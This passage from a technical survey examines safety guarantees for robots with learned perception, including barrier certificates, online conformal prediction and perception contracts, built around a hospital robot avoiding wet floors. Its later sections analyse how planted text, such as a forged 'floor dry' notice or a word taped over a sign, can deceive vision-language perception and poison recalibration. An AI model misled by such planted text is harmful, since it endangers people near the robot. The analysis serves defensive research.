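The barrier's proof assumes what Ravichandran and colleagues call safe initialisation, which means that while the robot is in the safe set, an update to h must not reclassify its current position as unsafe. Perception must therefore detect each hazard before the robot enters it. If the model recognises the water in corridor C only when the wheels are already on it, the assumption has failed and the barrier can no longer keep the robot out of the water.

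### Where the 10% risk figure comes from

CORE's probabilistic guarantee addresses the risk that this assumption fails. It uses a detection probability function, m, which gives the probability that one new observation reveals an unsafe region at a given position relative to the robot. The designer must choose m cautiously, because a hazard that is hard to detect in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next. The designer may also allow for a share γ of situations in which the model cannot detect the hazard at all.

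Let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest undetected unsafe region. The proof tracks c/(r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants. This quantity rises as the robot approaches the region and equals c/ℓ when the robot reaches it. More observations lower its expected value, because a nearby unsafe region is less likely to have gone undetected in all of them.

Under Theorem 1, the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region is at most δ if m is valid outside the set-aside situations, the robot starts with some clear space around it, and it always gathers enough observations to keep the expected value at or below (δ − γ)·c/ℓ. The proof uses Ville's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity whose expected value never rises has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Here, reaching the hazard means reaching 1/(δ − γ) times the cap,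 which has a probability of at most δ − γ. Adding γ for the set-aside situations gives δ.

Ravichandran and colleagues calculated a certificate with δ = 0.1, so at least 90% of trips should be safe. They calibrated m on 100 images from their own experimental set-up, in which the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. To be cautious, they used a lower bound of 75%.

The main text assigns a third of the total risk to γ, but the certificate in the appendix sets γ to zero. This assumes that the model detects at least 75% of hazards in every context, an assumption that Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge is not conservative. If the model instead fails completely in a quarter of contexts and works perfectly in the rest, the guarantee drops to 75% safe trips.

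The chance of missing a hazard depends heavily on whether perception errors are independent. If a robot looks at a hazard three times and each look independently has a 75% chance of detecting it, all three miss it 1.6% of the time. If whatever makes the first look miss the hazard also makes the other two miss it, all three miss it 25% of the time. A film of water under poor lighting is closer to the second case.

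The number of looks also depends on how fast the robot moves and how long each look takes. The certificate assumes three looks, based on a distance of 4 metres, a top speed of 0.35 metres per second and about 3 seconds per look. At that speed the robot covers the distance in 11.4 seconds. But the measured averages are 4.4 seconds for the model and 0.75 seconds to place its regions on the grid, so the robot has time for only two complete looks. With two independent looks, it would miss the hazard 6.3% of the time, four times as often as with three. A hospital would therefore need to recalculate the certificate with its own robot's timings or lower the speed limit.

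### CORE's tests and the missed wet floor sign

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area. In half of the 60 trials, an ordinary controller steered the robot toward somewhere unsafe, such as the far side of a line of cones. In the other half, the planned route was safe and the filter only had to let the robot through.

| Filter | Safe trips completed | Unsafe trips prevented |
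|---|---|---|
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| CORE with the correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| Rules written before the robot could see the scene | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

Reading the scene makes a large difference, since the filter with rules written in advance prevented only a sixth of the unsafe trips. The results give weaker support to the 10% certificate. Ravichandran and colleagues present the 93.3% as validation, but it comes from 28 successes in 30 trials. Even assuming independent trials, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 20% at 95% confidence. On a physical Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe trips, or 86.6%. Most failures there came from misplaced constraints or misidentified objects.

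One simulated failure closely matches the wet-floor example. A controller was steering the robot into an area of a hospital marked by a wet floor sign, which was visible in the camera image. The model listed a trash can and a table as obstacles, reported no hazards requiring a wider margin, and marked the floor as safe. It identified the sign in the other four trials of this task.

The error left out a ban and, by marking the floor as safe, also added safe points to the grid. Suppose the model misses the sign in three images and detects it in the fourth, and each image contributes the same number of points. Then 75% of the cell's points are marked safe, so the cell stays in the safe set even after the correct detection.

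### CoSMO: label sets that adjust during the trip

A fixed threshold becomes unreliable when the robot moves from one kind of room to another or encounters a new kind of object. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold as the robot drives. The robot divides the floor into cells 10 centimetres wide. A CLIP-based model converts the part of the image at each cell into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for each label, such as "bathtub". The distance between the two embeddings measures how poorly the label fits the cell.

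Distances have the advantage of staying the same when someone adds a label, whereas probabilities change because they must add up to one. In one test, the coverage of a fixed probability threshold fell to zero as the vocabulary grew from one label to four, while CoSMO's coverage stayed at about 90%.

The label set for an occupied cell contains every known label whose distance is at most the current threshold, Qₜ. The robot keeps the widest clearance that any label in the set requires. For example, if the set contains "chair", which needs no extra clearance, and "wet floor sign", which needs one metre, the robot stays a metre away.

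To adjust Qₜ, the robot needs the true labels afterwards. A larger model or a person, which Wang and colleagues call the expert oracle, supplies them after a delay of τ steps, along with the clearance for each new kind of object. The software finds the largest distance between a cell's embedding and its true label anywhere within 60 centimetres of the robot's earlier position. If this exceeds the current threshold, it records a miss, errₜ = 1, and otherwise a hit, errₜ = 0. It then updates a running value αₜ:

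αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate and η is the step size. The new threshold is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of past scores, so a lower αₜ means a higher threshold and larger label sets. The experiments use α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, which pulls the long-run error rate towards one in ten. Gibbs and Candès introduced this kind of update in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference, and Wang and colleagues extend it to delayed labels.

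### What CoSMO's bounds promise

Proposition 1 limits how far the average error can be from the target after T steps:

| (err₁ + … + err_T)/T − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η) / (Tη)

With a target error rate of 0.1, a starting value α₁ of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the right-hand side after 1,000 steps is (0.9 + 0.01)/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.091. The bound therefore allows an average error of up to about 0.19, nearly twice the target. After only 100 steps, it allows any error rate. With the experiments' step size of 0.05, the limit after 1,000 steps is about 0.12.

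The proof supports a tighter limit on excess misses. It shows that αₜ never falls below −η, because once αₜ is negative, the threshold becomes infinite and every known label enters the set. The average miss rate can therefore exceed the target by at most (α₁ + η)/(Tη). In the example, this excess is at most 0.011, so the average miss rate is at most about 0.11. The published bound is looser because it also covers sets that are too cautious and miss less often than intended.

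Proposition 1 makes no assumption about how the scenes arise, so they can change abruptly, and an attacker can choose them. But the proposition compares scores from an earlier scene with the current threshold, and does not establish that the sets were correct when the robot used them.

Proposition 2 addresses that question by further assuming that the distribution of scores changes by at most Δ per step and that past errors shift the probability of a miss by at most ε. The long-run error rate at the time of planning is then within τΔ + ε of the target. By a corollary, the long-run share of steps at which the robot is too close to something is at most α + τΔ + 2ε. With α = 0.1 and invented values of τ = 10, Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, this limit is 24%.

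The corollary also requires a perfect oracle, reliable detection of obstacles, a view of every nearby cell, and a planner that always keeps the calculated clearance. The true label of each nearby object must already be in the vocabulary.

### CoSMO's results

Wang and colleagues ran 2,195 search tasks in scanned buildings. They ended a run as soon as the robot had what they call a semantic collision, which means it came closer to an object than the object's label allowed.

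| Method | Runs with a semantic collision | Runs that found every target |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric obstacle avoidance | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Widest clearance around every obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CoSMO with a perfect oracle | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO with an object detector as the oracle | 10.5% | 16.5% |

CoSMO had 61.6% fewer semantic collisions than geometric avoidance. Most of that improvement came from using labels at all, since using only the most likely label reduced the collision rate from 25.5% to 13.1%. Using conformal sets reduced it further to 9.8%, but fewer searches were completed.

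Raising the coverage target had little visible effect on collisions. In a smaller test with 330 runs, the collision rate was 9.1% with a target of 20% and 8.2% with a target of 80%, a difference of about three runs. These results support CoSMO as a practical method, but they do not show that higher coverage made the robot safer.

On a physical four-legged robot, the label sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, while the single most likely label was correct 58.06% of the time. The robot still had a semantic collision in 5 of 30 trials. Collisions can still happen when the coverage target is met, because the target applies to steps and each trial contains many steps. If a robot exactly meets a 10% error target over 1,000 steps, a nearby label set is wrong at 100 of them.

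### Averages and worst cases

An average-case guarantee limits how often something fails over many cases, while a worst-case guarantee holds in every case of a stated kind. The results above differ in their assumptions and in what they average over.

| Result | What it limits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | Share of trips that fail | New environments resemble the calibration ones; no sensor failures |
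| CORE, Theorem 1 | Probability of ever entering an unsafe region on a trip | The detection function is valid outside the set-aside situations |
| CoSMO, Proposition 1 | Share of steps that fail the delayed check | True labels arrive afterwards; no assumption about the scenes |
| CoSMO, corollary | Long-run share of steps with too little clearance | Limited change in scores, a perfect oracle and reliable obstacle detection |

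None of these limits rules out a cluster of errors at one hazard. If wet floors occur in 8% of the environments a robot enters, it could drive into the water every time and still complete 92% of trips safely. CORE's theorem has the same weakness if the wet floors belong to the set-aside share γ. With γ = 0, the theorem covers them, but only if the detection rate holds for wet floors.

CoSMO's update responds to a cluster of misses, but perhaps not soon enough. With α₁ = 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and no delay, the robot can miss 12 times in a row before αₜ becomes negative and every known label enters the sets. If the robot crosses the wet patch in ten steps and misses at each one, the correction comes too late, yet those misses are only 1% of a 1,000-step trip.

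A run of easy scenes makes a longer cluster of misses possible, because each hit raises αₜ and shrinks the sets. Proposition 1 allows 890 hits followed by 110 consecutive misses, an average error of 11%. This sequence is unlikely to occur by accident, because the scores would have to keep falling during the easy scenes. But Proposition 1 covers any sequence, so it does not rule this one out.

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that can reach 90% average coverage without using the images, by returning every possible label 90% of the time and no labels the rest of the time. The paper's method prevents this by requiring the target coverage separately for each threshold it uses and for each group of cases the user specifies. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every case in response to what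 the algorithm has done so far.

A hospital could name "cells in corridor C" or "images that contain writing" as groups, so that good results elsewhere would not compensate for misses there. The gap between a group's coverage and the target shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of cases in the group, so after 100 cases it could still be about ten percentage points, before constants and logarithmic factors. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the simpler update used by CoSMO to groups as well. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents a related method that gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one.

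The software must be able to tell which groups a case belongs to before it receives the true label. It can therefore use the group "images with writing", but it cannot use the two groups for which the hospital most needs a guarantee: "wet floors that the camera reports as dry" and "signs that someone has forged".

Better coverage against arbitrary sequences also requires longer prediction intervals. Srinivas (2025) proves in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that an algorithm that keeps its intervals close to the shortest useful length must make several times the target number of errors on some sequences. A robot faces a similar tradeoff, because larger label sets keep it away from disguised hazards but can stop it from going through doorways.

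### When planted text reaches the calibration

Testing can measure how often perception fails under the conditions tested. CORE's 100 calibration images came from its own experiments, which used unsafe destinations but no misleading notices. The 75% detection rate therefore does not apply to a corridor with a forged "floor dry" notice. If the notice deceives the model once, it is likely to do so in every image that contains it, so the three looks in the certificate offer little more protection than one. Setting aside a share γ of contexts does not solve this, because an attacker can create a set-aside context on any trip.

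CoSMO can correct some deceptions if the oracle is not deceived too. Suppose someone sticks the word "chair" over a wet floor sign, and the robot's model takes the sign for a chair. If the oracle identifies the sign correctly, the software records a miss and enlarges the label sets. But if the oracle also accepts the false word, the embedding matches the supposed true label, so the software records a hit and raises αₜ, which makes the robot slightly less cautious. Proposition 1 still holds for the recorded errors, but they no longer measure mistakes about the world.

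Both models might well fail together. CoSMO labels obstacles with features from CLIP, the model on which researchers first demonstrated typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, cites an average accuracy loss of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models. Wang and colleagues tested an oracle that made ordinary mistakes, but they did not test one misled by a planted word.

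A deceived oracle can also do lasting damage, because CoSMO never changes a label or its clearance after registering them. If a false notice led the oracle to assign no clearance to wet floor signs, the robot would keep using that value after someone removed the notice.

Another weakness is that the label set is empty when no known label is close enough to the image. By default, CoSMO then adds no semantic clearance and relies on geometric obstacle avoidance. An attacker could exploit this by making a hazard look unlike anything in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues show that using the largest possible clearance for empty sets would preserve their guarantee for those cells. They found no consistent benefit in their tests, where at most 6.45% of semantic collisions happened before the robot had learned the relevant label. However, the tests did not include an attacker trying to cause empty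 sets, and the larger clearance does not help when the set contains only wrong labels.

CoSMO has a more basic gap with the water itself, because it adds clearance only around cells that the depth camera marks as occupied, and a thin film of water looks like empty floor. The robot would keep away from a wet floor sign that it recognised, but without a sign it would have no label set for the water.

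### Conformal methods built for attackers

Some researchers have extended conformal prediction to inputs that an attacker has altered. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that changes too small for a person to notice can sharply reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction, because the altered images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. Robust methods enlarge the label sets so that coverage holds for any change within a stated limit, often a maximum total change to the pixel values.

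Some of these guarantees hold only on average. Earlier robust methods ensured that if the prediction set for a clean image contained the true label, the set for the altered image would contain it too. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs much less computation, but it guarantees only that sets for altered images contain the true label at a chosen rate, averaged over images. A hospital worried about one particular sign should prefer the earlier, stronger guarantee.

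Other work keeps the ordinary small prediction sets and calculates how much coverage remains under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds how far coverage can fall, for every size of change at once. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead calibrate on attacked images, which can keep coverage close to the target over a range of attack strengths. A hospital could do the same by including planted notices in its calibration images, although the resulting error rate would apply only to notices like those it included.

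An attacker may also corrupt the calibration data, which security researchers call poisoning. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) criticises an earlier method for covering only attacks on new inputs. If a robot recalibrates as it drives, a sign that deceives the labelling oracle has the same effect as poisoning, so a guarantee for CoSMO would have to cover both poisoning and attacks on new inputs.

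An attacker can also target the size of the prediction sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets as large as possible, so that they carry little information. If a robot keeps the widest clearance in each set, this attack could make it rule out both corridors without causing any coverage errors.

The limits in these methods fit a printed sign poorly, because a sign can change many pixels by a large amount and its words may matter more than its appearance. *QuISE* (2026) used 600 image-question pairs to compare changes that kept the meaning of planted text, such as blurring or rotating it, with changes that replaced or removed the words. It identified meaning as the main cause of the attacks' success. A limit on the area that an attacker can cover, as in *CertVLA* (2026), describes a notice taped to a wall more accurately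 than one that allows only small changes across the whole image.

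## Contracts that say what perception must get right

A low error rate does not protect the robot if the few errors occur on wet floors. A designer can instead write a perception contract, which lists the reports that the robot can safely receive in each situation, and then prove that the robot keeps its rules as long as perception gives only those reports. The contract allows any number of harmless errors but no dangerous ones.

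### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Perception contracts are a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard method for verifying systems that are too complicated to analyse in one piece. Engineers state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*). Two components fit together if the guarantees of the first satisfy the assumptions of the second.

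For example, the hospital robot's controller might guarantee that the robot stays off wet floors, assuming that perception never reports a wet floor as dry. Perception would have to guarantee this, and could do so only under further assumptions about the lighting, the camera and what people have put in the scene.

Engineers rarely have a specification for a neural network, so they have to work out what perception should guarantee. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, derive this requirement from the perception errors that the rest of the system can tolerate. These errors depend on the situation. For example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error in its estimated position than a car at the edge.

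Formally, a perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed reports. Let h(x, e) be the report that perception gives in state x and environment e, where e covers conditions such as lighting and weather. Let g(y) be the controller's action on report y, and f(x, u) the state that follows x after action u. Let S be a set of safe states in which the controller could keep the robot forever if perception were perfect. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) require two things of a contract over a range of environments E′:

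- **Conformance:** for every state x in S and every environment e in E′, the report h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state x in S and every report y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in S.

Conformance and correctness together imply safety. If the robot is in a state in S, conformance ensures that it receives one of the allowed reports, and correctness ensures that the controller's response to any of those reports leads to another state in S. The same argument applies at every later step, so the robot never leaves S.

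A larger M makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, an earlier study of this approach by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, notes that M(x) could contain every possible report. Any perception system would then conform to the contract, but the contract would be useless for proving safety.

Engineers can use software to prove correctness because they have the controller's code and equations for the robot's motion. They cannot prove conformance this way because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true states. For the hospital robot, such a specification would have to describe every picture a camera could take of a wet floor. Engineers therefore test conformance on images whose true states they know.

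### A contract for the hospital's floors

Suppose that perception gives one of three reports about each region's floor: "wet", "unknown" or "dry". The contract for R1, the rule that keeps the robot out of wet regions, is:

M(wet) = {wet, unknown}

M(dry) = {wet, unknown, dry}

Perception may therefore report a wet floor as wet or unknown, but never as dry. The controller lets the robot enter a region only if the latest report on it is "dry".

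| True floor | Report | Does the contract allow it? | Controller | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | Yes | Keeps the robot out | Kept |
| Wet | Unknown | Yes | Keeps the robot out | Kept |
| Wet | Dry | No | Lets the robot in | Can be broken |
| Dry | Wet | Yes | Keeps the robot out | Kept |
| Dry | Unknown | Yes | Keeps the robot out | Kept |
| Dry | Dry | Yes | Lets the robot in | Kept |

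The proof of R1 also assumes that the robot starts on the ward, outside all three regions; that it correctly identifies the region it is about to enter; and that no floor becomes wet between the report and the moment the robot leaves that region.

R1 holds at the start because the robot is on the ward. Suppose it has held up to some step. If the robot stays in its current region, the floor there is still dry, because it was dry when the robot entered and stays dry until the robot leaves. If the robot enters a new region, the controller must have received the report "dry". The contract rules out that report for a wet floor, so the new region's floor is dry. R1 therefore holds at the next step and, by induction, at every step.

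This contract follows the polarity of R1, so perception may report water where there is none but must not miss any. If corridor C has not been in the camera's view, the software must report "unknown" rather than leave the entry blank, and the robot stays out.

To test whether perception meets the contract, the hospital could photograph 300 wet floors and count how often perception reports "dry". If it never does, the hospital can be 90% confident that the true rate is below about 0.8% for floors and lighting like those in the photographs. But the proof requires a rate of zero. A perception system could also pass the test by reporting "unknown" every time, so the hospital would have to measure separately how often the robot completes its deliveries.

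### What the lane-keeping and landing tests established

Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated electric vehicle that used a neural network to find its lane. They divided the possible positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they fitted a simple formula to the network's estimates and made the set of allowed estimates around the formula's output as large as the safety proof permitted. In some cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside this set.

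Near the centre of the lane, almost none did. The proof required that the car's combined distance and angle from the centre line never grow, which a car that is already centred can hardly achieve with an imperfect estimate. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the requirement near the centre, where a small drift is harmless. Their software then found contracts for all 30 cells in which every training image was safe, even when the car's speed could vary. On simulated drives not used for training, these contracts correctly classified about 99.9% of estimates as keeping or breaking the requirement.

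These percentages describe perception reports, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading them as the probability that the whole system is safe. The percentages depend on how the researchers sampled positions and conditions. A real car may spend more time in conditions where its perception fails, and a single failure there may take it out of its lane.

Checking reports against a contract can still reveal dangers even when the outcome is safe. In one of Astorga and colleagues' examples, a car is in the rightmost of three lanes and pointing towards the middle one, but its perception system detects only two lanes. The car therefore fails to steer back to the right. At low speed it still meets the safety requirement, so a monitor that checks only the car's behaviour detects no fault. The same estimate would cause the car to break the requirement at a higher speed, and it violates the contract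 at either speed. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a false "dry" report about corridor C on a day when the robot happened to take corridor D. The hospital could detect this error only if it knew the true state of the floor, so this kind of monitoring suits test areas with extra sensors.

The range of environments, E′, also needs careful choice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied an aircraft that uses a camera to land. They began with a wide range of light levels and sun angles, built a contract from sampled images and tried to prove that the aircraft would stay within its approach corridor. When the proof failed, their algorithm removed environments where perception performed badly, divided the starting positions into smaller groups and tried again, succeeding after 12 rounds.

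The final range was irregular. It excluded some conditions with nearly normal light, because sun glare hid the runway markings, but included some darker conditions in which the sun made up for the weak light. Li and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a drone that flies through a series of gates.

| | Reports within the contract | Simulated runs inside the range that met the requirement | Runs outside the range that broke it |
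|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Drone and gates | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The runs outside the range show that the algorithm found real limits. The runs inside it are harder to interpret, because the proof assumes that every report is within the contract. About 410 of the 30,000 reports in the 30 landings fell outside it, or roughly 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, but the proof alone does not explain why. In one of them, the aircraft left the set of positions calculated as reachable in the proof.

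Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later studied the same landing problem in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. They replaced the safe set with a stability condition that requires the aircraft to converge on its planned path. They also used Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare, with varying light and snow. The proof still depends on conformance, which they again measured from samples.

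### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A contract maps true states to reports, but a moving robot has only the report. To use the contract at run time, the robot needs its preimage, which is the set of true states that could have produced a given report:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

For the hospital's floors, M⁻¹(dry) contains only "dry", while M⁻¹(unknown) and M⁻¹(wet) both contain "wet" and "dry". If perception conforms to the contract, the true state x is always in the preimage of the report y, because conformance means that y is in M(x), which is the condition for x to be in M⁻¹(y).

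In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to produce such sets from pairs of estimates and true values. They used it to land a small drone on a pad whose position the drone had to estimate with a camera. The sets missed the pad's true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases, and the drone landed safely only when it used them. The training penalised large sets, because a set containing every possible position would never be wrong but would not help the drone land.

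Kobayashi and colleagues' method for the heated pool allows only actions that are safe for every state consistent with the reading. Miao and colleagues simplify this by acting as if the true state were the riskiest one in the preimage. Their rule requires a function J that scores the risk of each state. If one state scores at least as high as another, any action that keeps the robot in S when starting from the first must also do so when starting from the second.

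The controller receives a report y, finds the state x̂ with the highest score among the states in both M⁻¹(y) and S, and takes the action it would take in x̂. The system then stays in S (Theorem 1). To see why, suppose the true state x is in S. Conformance ensures that x is also in M⁻¹(y), so x is one of the candidates and scores no higher than x̂. The controller's action is safe in x̂ and therefore also in x, so the next state is in S. On the hospital robot, "wet" is riskier than "dry", so the robot responds to a report of "unknown" as if the floor were wet. This is the same controller as in the floor contract.

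The condition on J suits dangers that lie in one direction. Braking hard enough to avoid a vehicle 10 metres ahead is also enough at 20 metres. The condition is harder to meet for lane position. One of Miao and colleagues' examples measures risk by distance from the centre of the lane, so the left and right edges are equally risky. But steering right moves a car at the left edge back towards the centre and takes a car at the right edge out of its lane. If the preimage includes both edges, this J does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

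Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, on a cruise-control system that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real vision software, it was safe in only the 9 scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, which all had fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the other vehicle.

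The researchers had no exact preimage, so they trained a neural network to estimate one from about 5,000 pairs of reports and true states. Acting on the riskiest state in the estimated preimage restored safety in 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) and kept the 9 safe ones safe. In the 33 restored scenarios, the car took an average of 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception, so its safety did not come from stopping or crawling along.

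In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the estimated preimage, according to the logs. For example, if the preimage contains distances from 20 to 30 metres but the vehicle ahead is 12 metres away, even the riskiest candidate, 20 metres, overestimates the distance. These crashes and lane departures do not contradict the theorem, because its condition was not met.

The choice of controller also mattered. One controller had nine of the 12 failures, another had three, and the third was safe in all 15 of its foggy and rainy scenarios. On separate test data, the estimated preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so some of the successful drives probably also included reports that broke the contract, with the car recovering before they caused harm.

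### Moving to a new environment

A contract tested in one hospital may not hold in another with shinier floors. Peper and colleagues developed a three-step method that proves a probability of safety in one environment and then estimates whether the proof applies in a new one.

The researchers divide the possible states into small tiles and count what perception reports in each. From these counts they calculate a range for the probability of each report. For example, if perception reports "dry" in 4 of 200 images of a wet floor, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. They put these ranges into an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of moving between states are known only to lie within intervals.

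A program called a probabilistic model checker searches those intervals for the combination of probabilities that makes the system most likely to break its rule. It returns an upper limit β on the probability of a violation, so the system keeps the rule with probability at least 1 − β. In the floor example, the worst case would use the 5% rate.

**Checking the new environment.** The researchers collect new reports and calculate how strongly these support the belief that the new environment's probabilities lie within the old intervals. This Bayesian calculation starts with the prior belief that all probabilities are equally plausible and updates it with the data. If perception reported "dry" for 1 of 100 wet floors in the new hospital, the probability that the true rate of this error lies between 0.5% and 5% would be about 86%. If it reported "dry" for 10 of 100, that probability would fall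 to about 1%.

The result is a guarantee with one probability inside another. If 1 − γ is the belief that the new environment fits the model, then

Pr [ Pr(a run keeps the rule) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the hospital could be 80% confident that the robot would follow R1 on at least 95% of trips. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that the new building does not fit the model, in which case the method sets no limit on how often the robot breaks the rule.

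Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker proved a lower bound on the agent's probability of success, which ranged from 69% to 84% depending on where the agent started. The agent succeeded in every test run in the original environment.

Much of this gap probably arises because the model is coarse. In a separate test, halving the width of the tiles raised the proven probability from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same agent. A low 1 − β can therefore result from a coarse model rather than a dangerous robot.

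The researchers then added a constant error to the estimates to create new environments.

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Belief that the environment fits the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (four data sets) | 100% | 65–78% |
| Shifted (ten environments) | 2.5–50.5% | 0% |

The belief separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. Each one moved the estimated target by at least 2.45 units, more than the 2-unit distance the agent had to get within. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not confidently say whether those environments fitted the model. The test therefore provides little evidence about gradual changes, such as a slightly shinier floor.

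The other case was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model checker proved a 99.91% probability of reaching the top within 200 steps from two starting states. In both, the car was already close to the top and moving quickly towards it, which is much easier than starting in the valley. The researchers did not report a comparison with shifted environments for this case.

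Peper and colleagues calculate a belief for each tile and report the median, because tiles with little data can have very low values. With a median of 78%, half the tiles have a belief of 78% or less, and some may not fit the model at all. If wet floors occupy only a few tiles, the median could stay high even when perception failed on all of them.

The theorem, by contrast, requires the whole model to fit. Even the lowest belief for any tile would overstate the chance of that, since all the tiles have to fit at once. The agent's model has 576 tiles. If each had an independent 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be about 0.3%.

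### A notice that breaks the contract

Suppose the hospital has tested its floor contract under every kind of lighting in the building, and perception has never reported a wet floor as dry. Someone then tapes up a notice in corridor C that reads "floor dry, safe for robots". The vision-language model reads it and reports "dry", although the floor is wet.

The contract allows only "wet" or "unknown" for a wet floor, so conformance fails. The proof that the controller is correct remains valid, because it covers only reports the contract allows. But the safety theorem requires both conformance and a correct controller, so it guarantees nothing about this trip. The robot may take corridor D for some other reason and stay dry, or it may drive into the water.

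The earlier test results don't protect against this either, because none of the 300 photographs contained a false notice. Peper and colleagues' check has the same limitation, since the belief is based on data collected before the notice went up.

The hospital could limit the guarantee to trips with no misleading notices, much as the landing study excluded conditions with too much glare. But an airport can measure the light before an aircraft lands, while the robot cannot tell whether a notice about the floor is false unless it already knows the state of the floor. Because nobody can check the assumption during the trip, the robot would not know when to stop relying on the guarantee.

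Alternatively, the hospital could widen E′ to include such notices. Perception can now report "dry" for a wet floor, so conformance requires a larger contract:

M(wet) = {wet, unknown, dry}

M(dry) = {wet, unknown, dry}

The two sets are identical, and the preimage of every report contains both "wet" and "dry". The controller's only information about the floor is the report, so if it lets the robot enter a dry corridor after the report "dry", it will also let the robot enter a wet one after the same report. The only correct controller treats every floor as wet. It keeps the robot out of both corridors and the pharmacy, so R1 holds but the medicines never leave the ward.

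To make deliveries possible again, the hospital has to change what the controller receives. The perception software could report "wet" when it detects a written warning and "unknown" when it detects any other writing, so that a notice would never lead to the report "dry". The original contract would then hold over the wider range as long as the text detector never missed a notice and the camera never mistook a wet floor without writing for a dry one. However, the robot would also avoid every corridor with a poster on the wall.

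The other option is to add a source that a notice cannot influence, such as a moisture sensor that scans the floor ahead of the wheels. The report then has two parts, one from the camera and one from the sensor. The new contract allows the camera to report anything, but the sensor must never report a wet floor as dry. If the controller lets the robot in only when the sensor reports "dry", the proof of R1 still holds with the sensor's report in place of the camera's.

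This guarantee covers any notice on the wall, including one that the hospital never thought to test. It depends on the sensor detecting a thin film of water on every type of floor in the building, early enough for the robot to stop. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensor. Redundant sensors help only if an attacker cannot corrupt too many of them at once.

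## Guarantees that bound what an attacker can corrupt

A moisture sensor protects the robot from a forged notice only if nobody has tampered with the sensor. Control theorists have worked out what a system can still establish when an attacker controls some of its sensors. They assume the attacker can make those sensors report anything, and limit only how many sensors, or which combinations, the attacker controls. The resulting guarantees cover every attack within that limit, including untested ones.

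### Recovering the truth from partly false readings

Researchers call this problem secure state estimation. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, drew on error correction, the technique that lets a receiver repair a message after some of its symbols have changed. The usual model has p sensors and two equations:

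x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, such as the robot's position and speed, u is the motor command, and y is the list of sensor readings. The model is linear, with fixed matrices A, B and C. The attacker chooses e, whose entries can take any value for up to q corrupted sensors and are zero for the rest. The attacker may know everything about the system. The robot knows q but not which sensors are corrupted.

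A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. If an attacker can corrupt up to q sensors and there is no noise, the robot can recover its exact state if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2q sensors.

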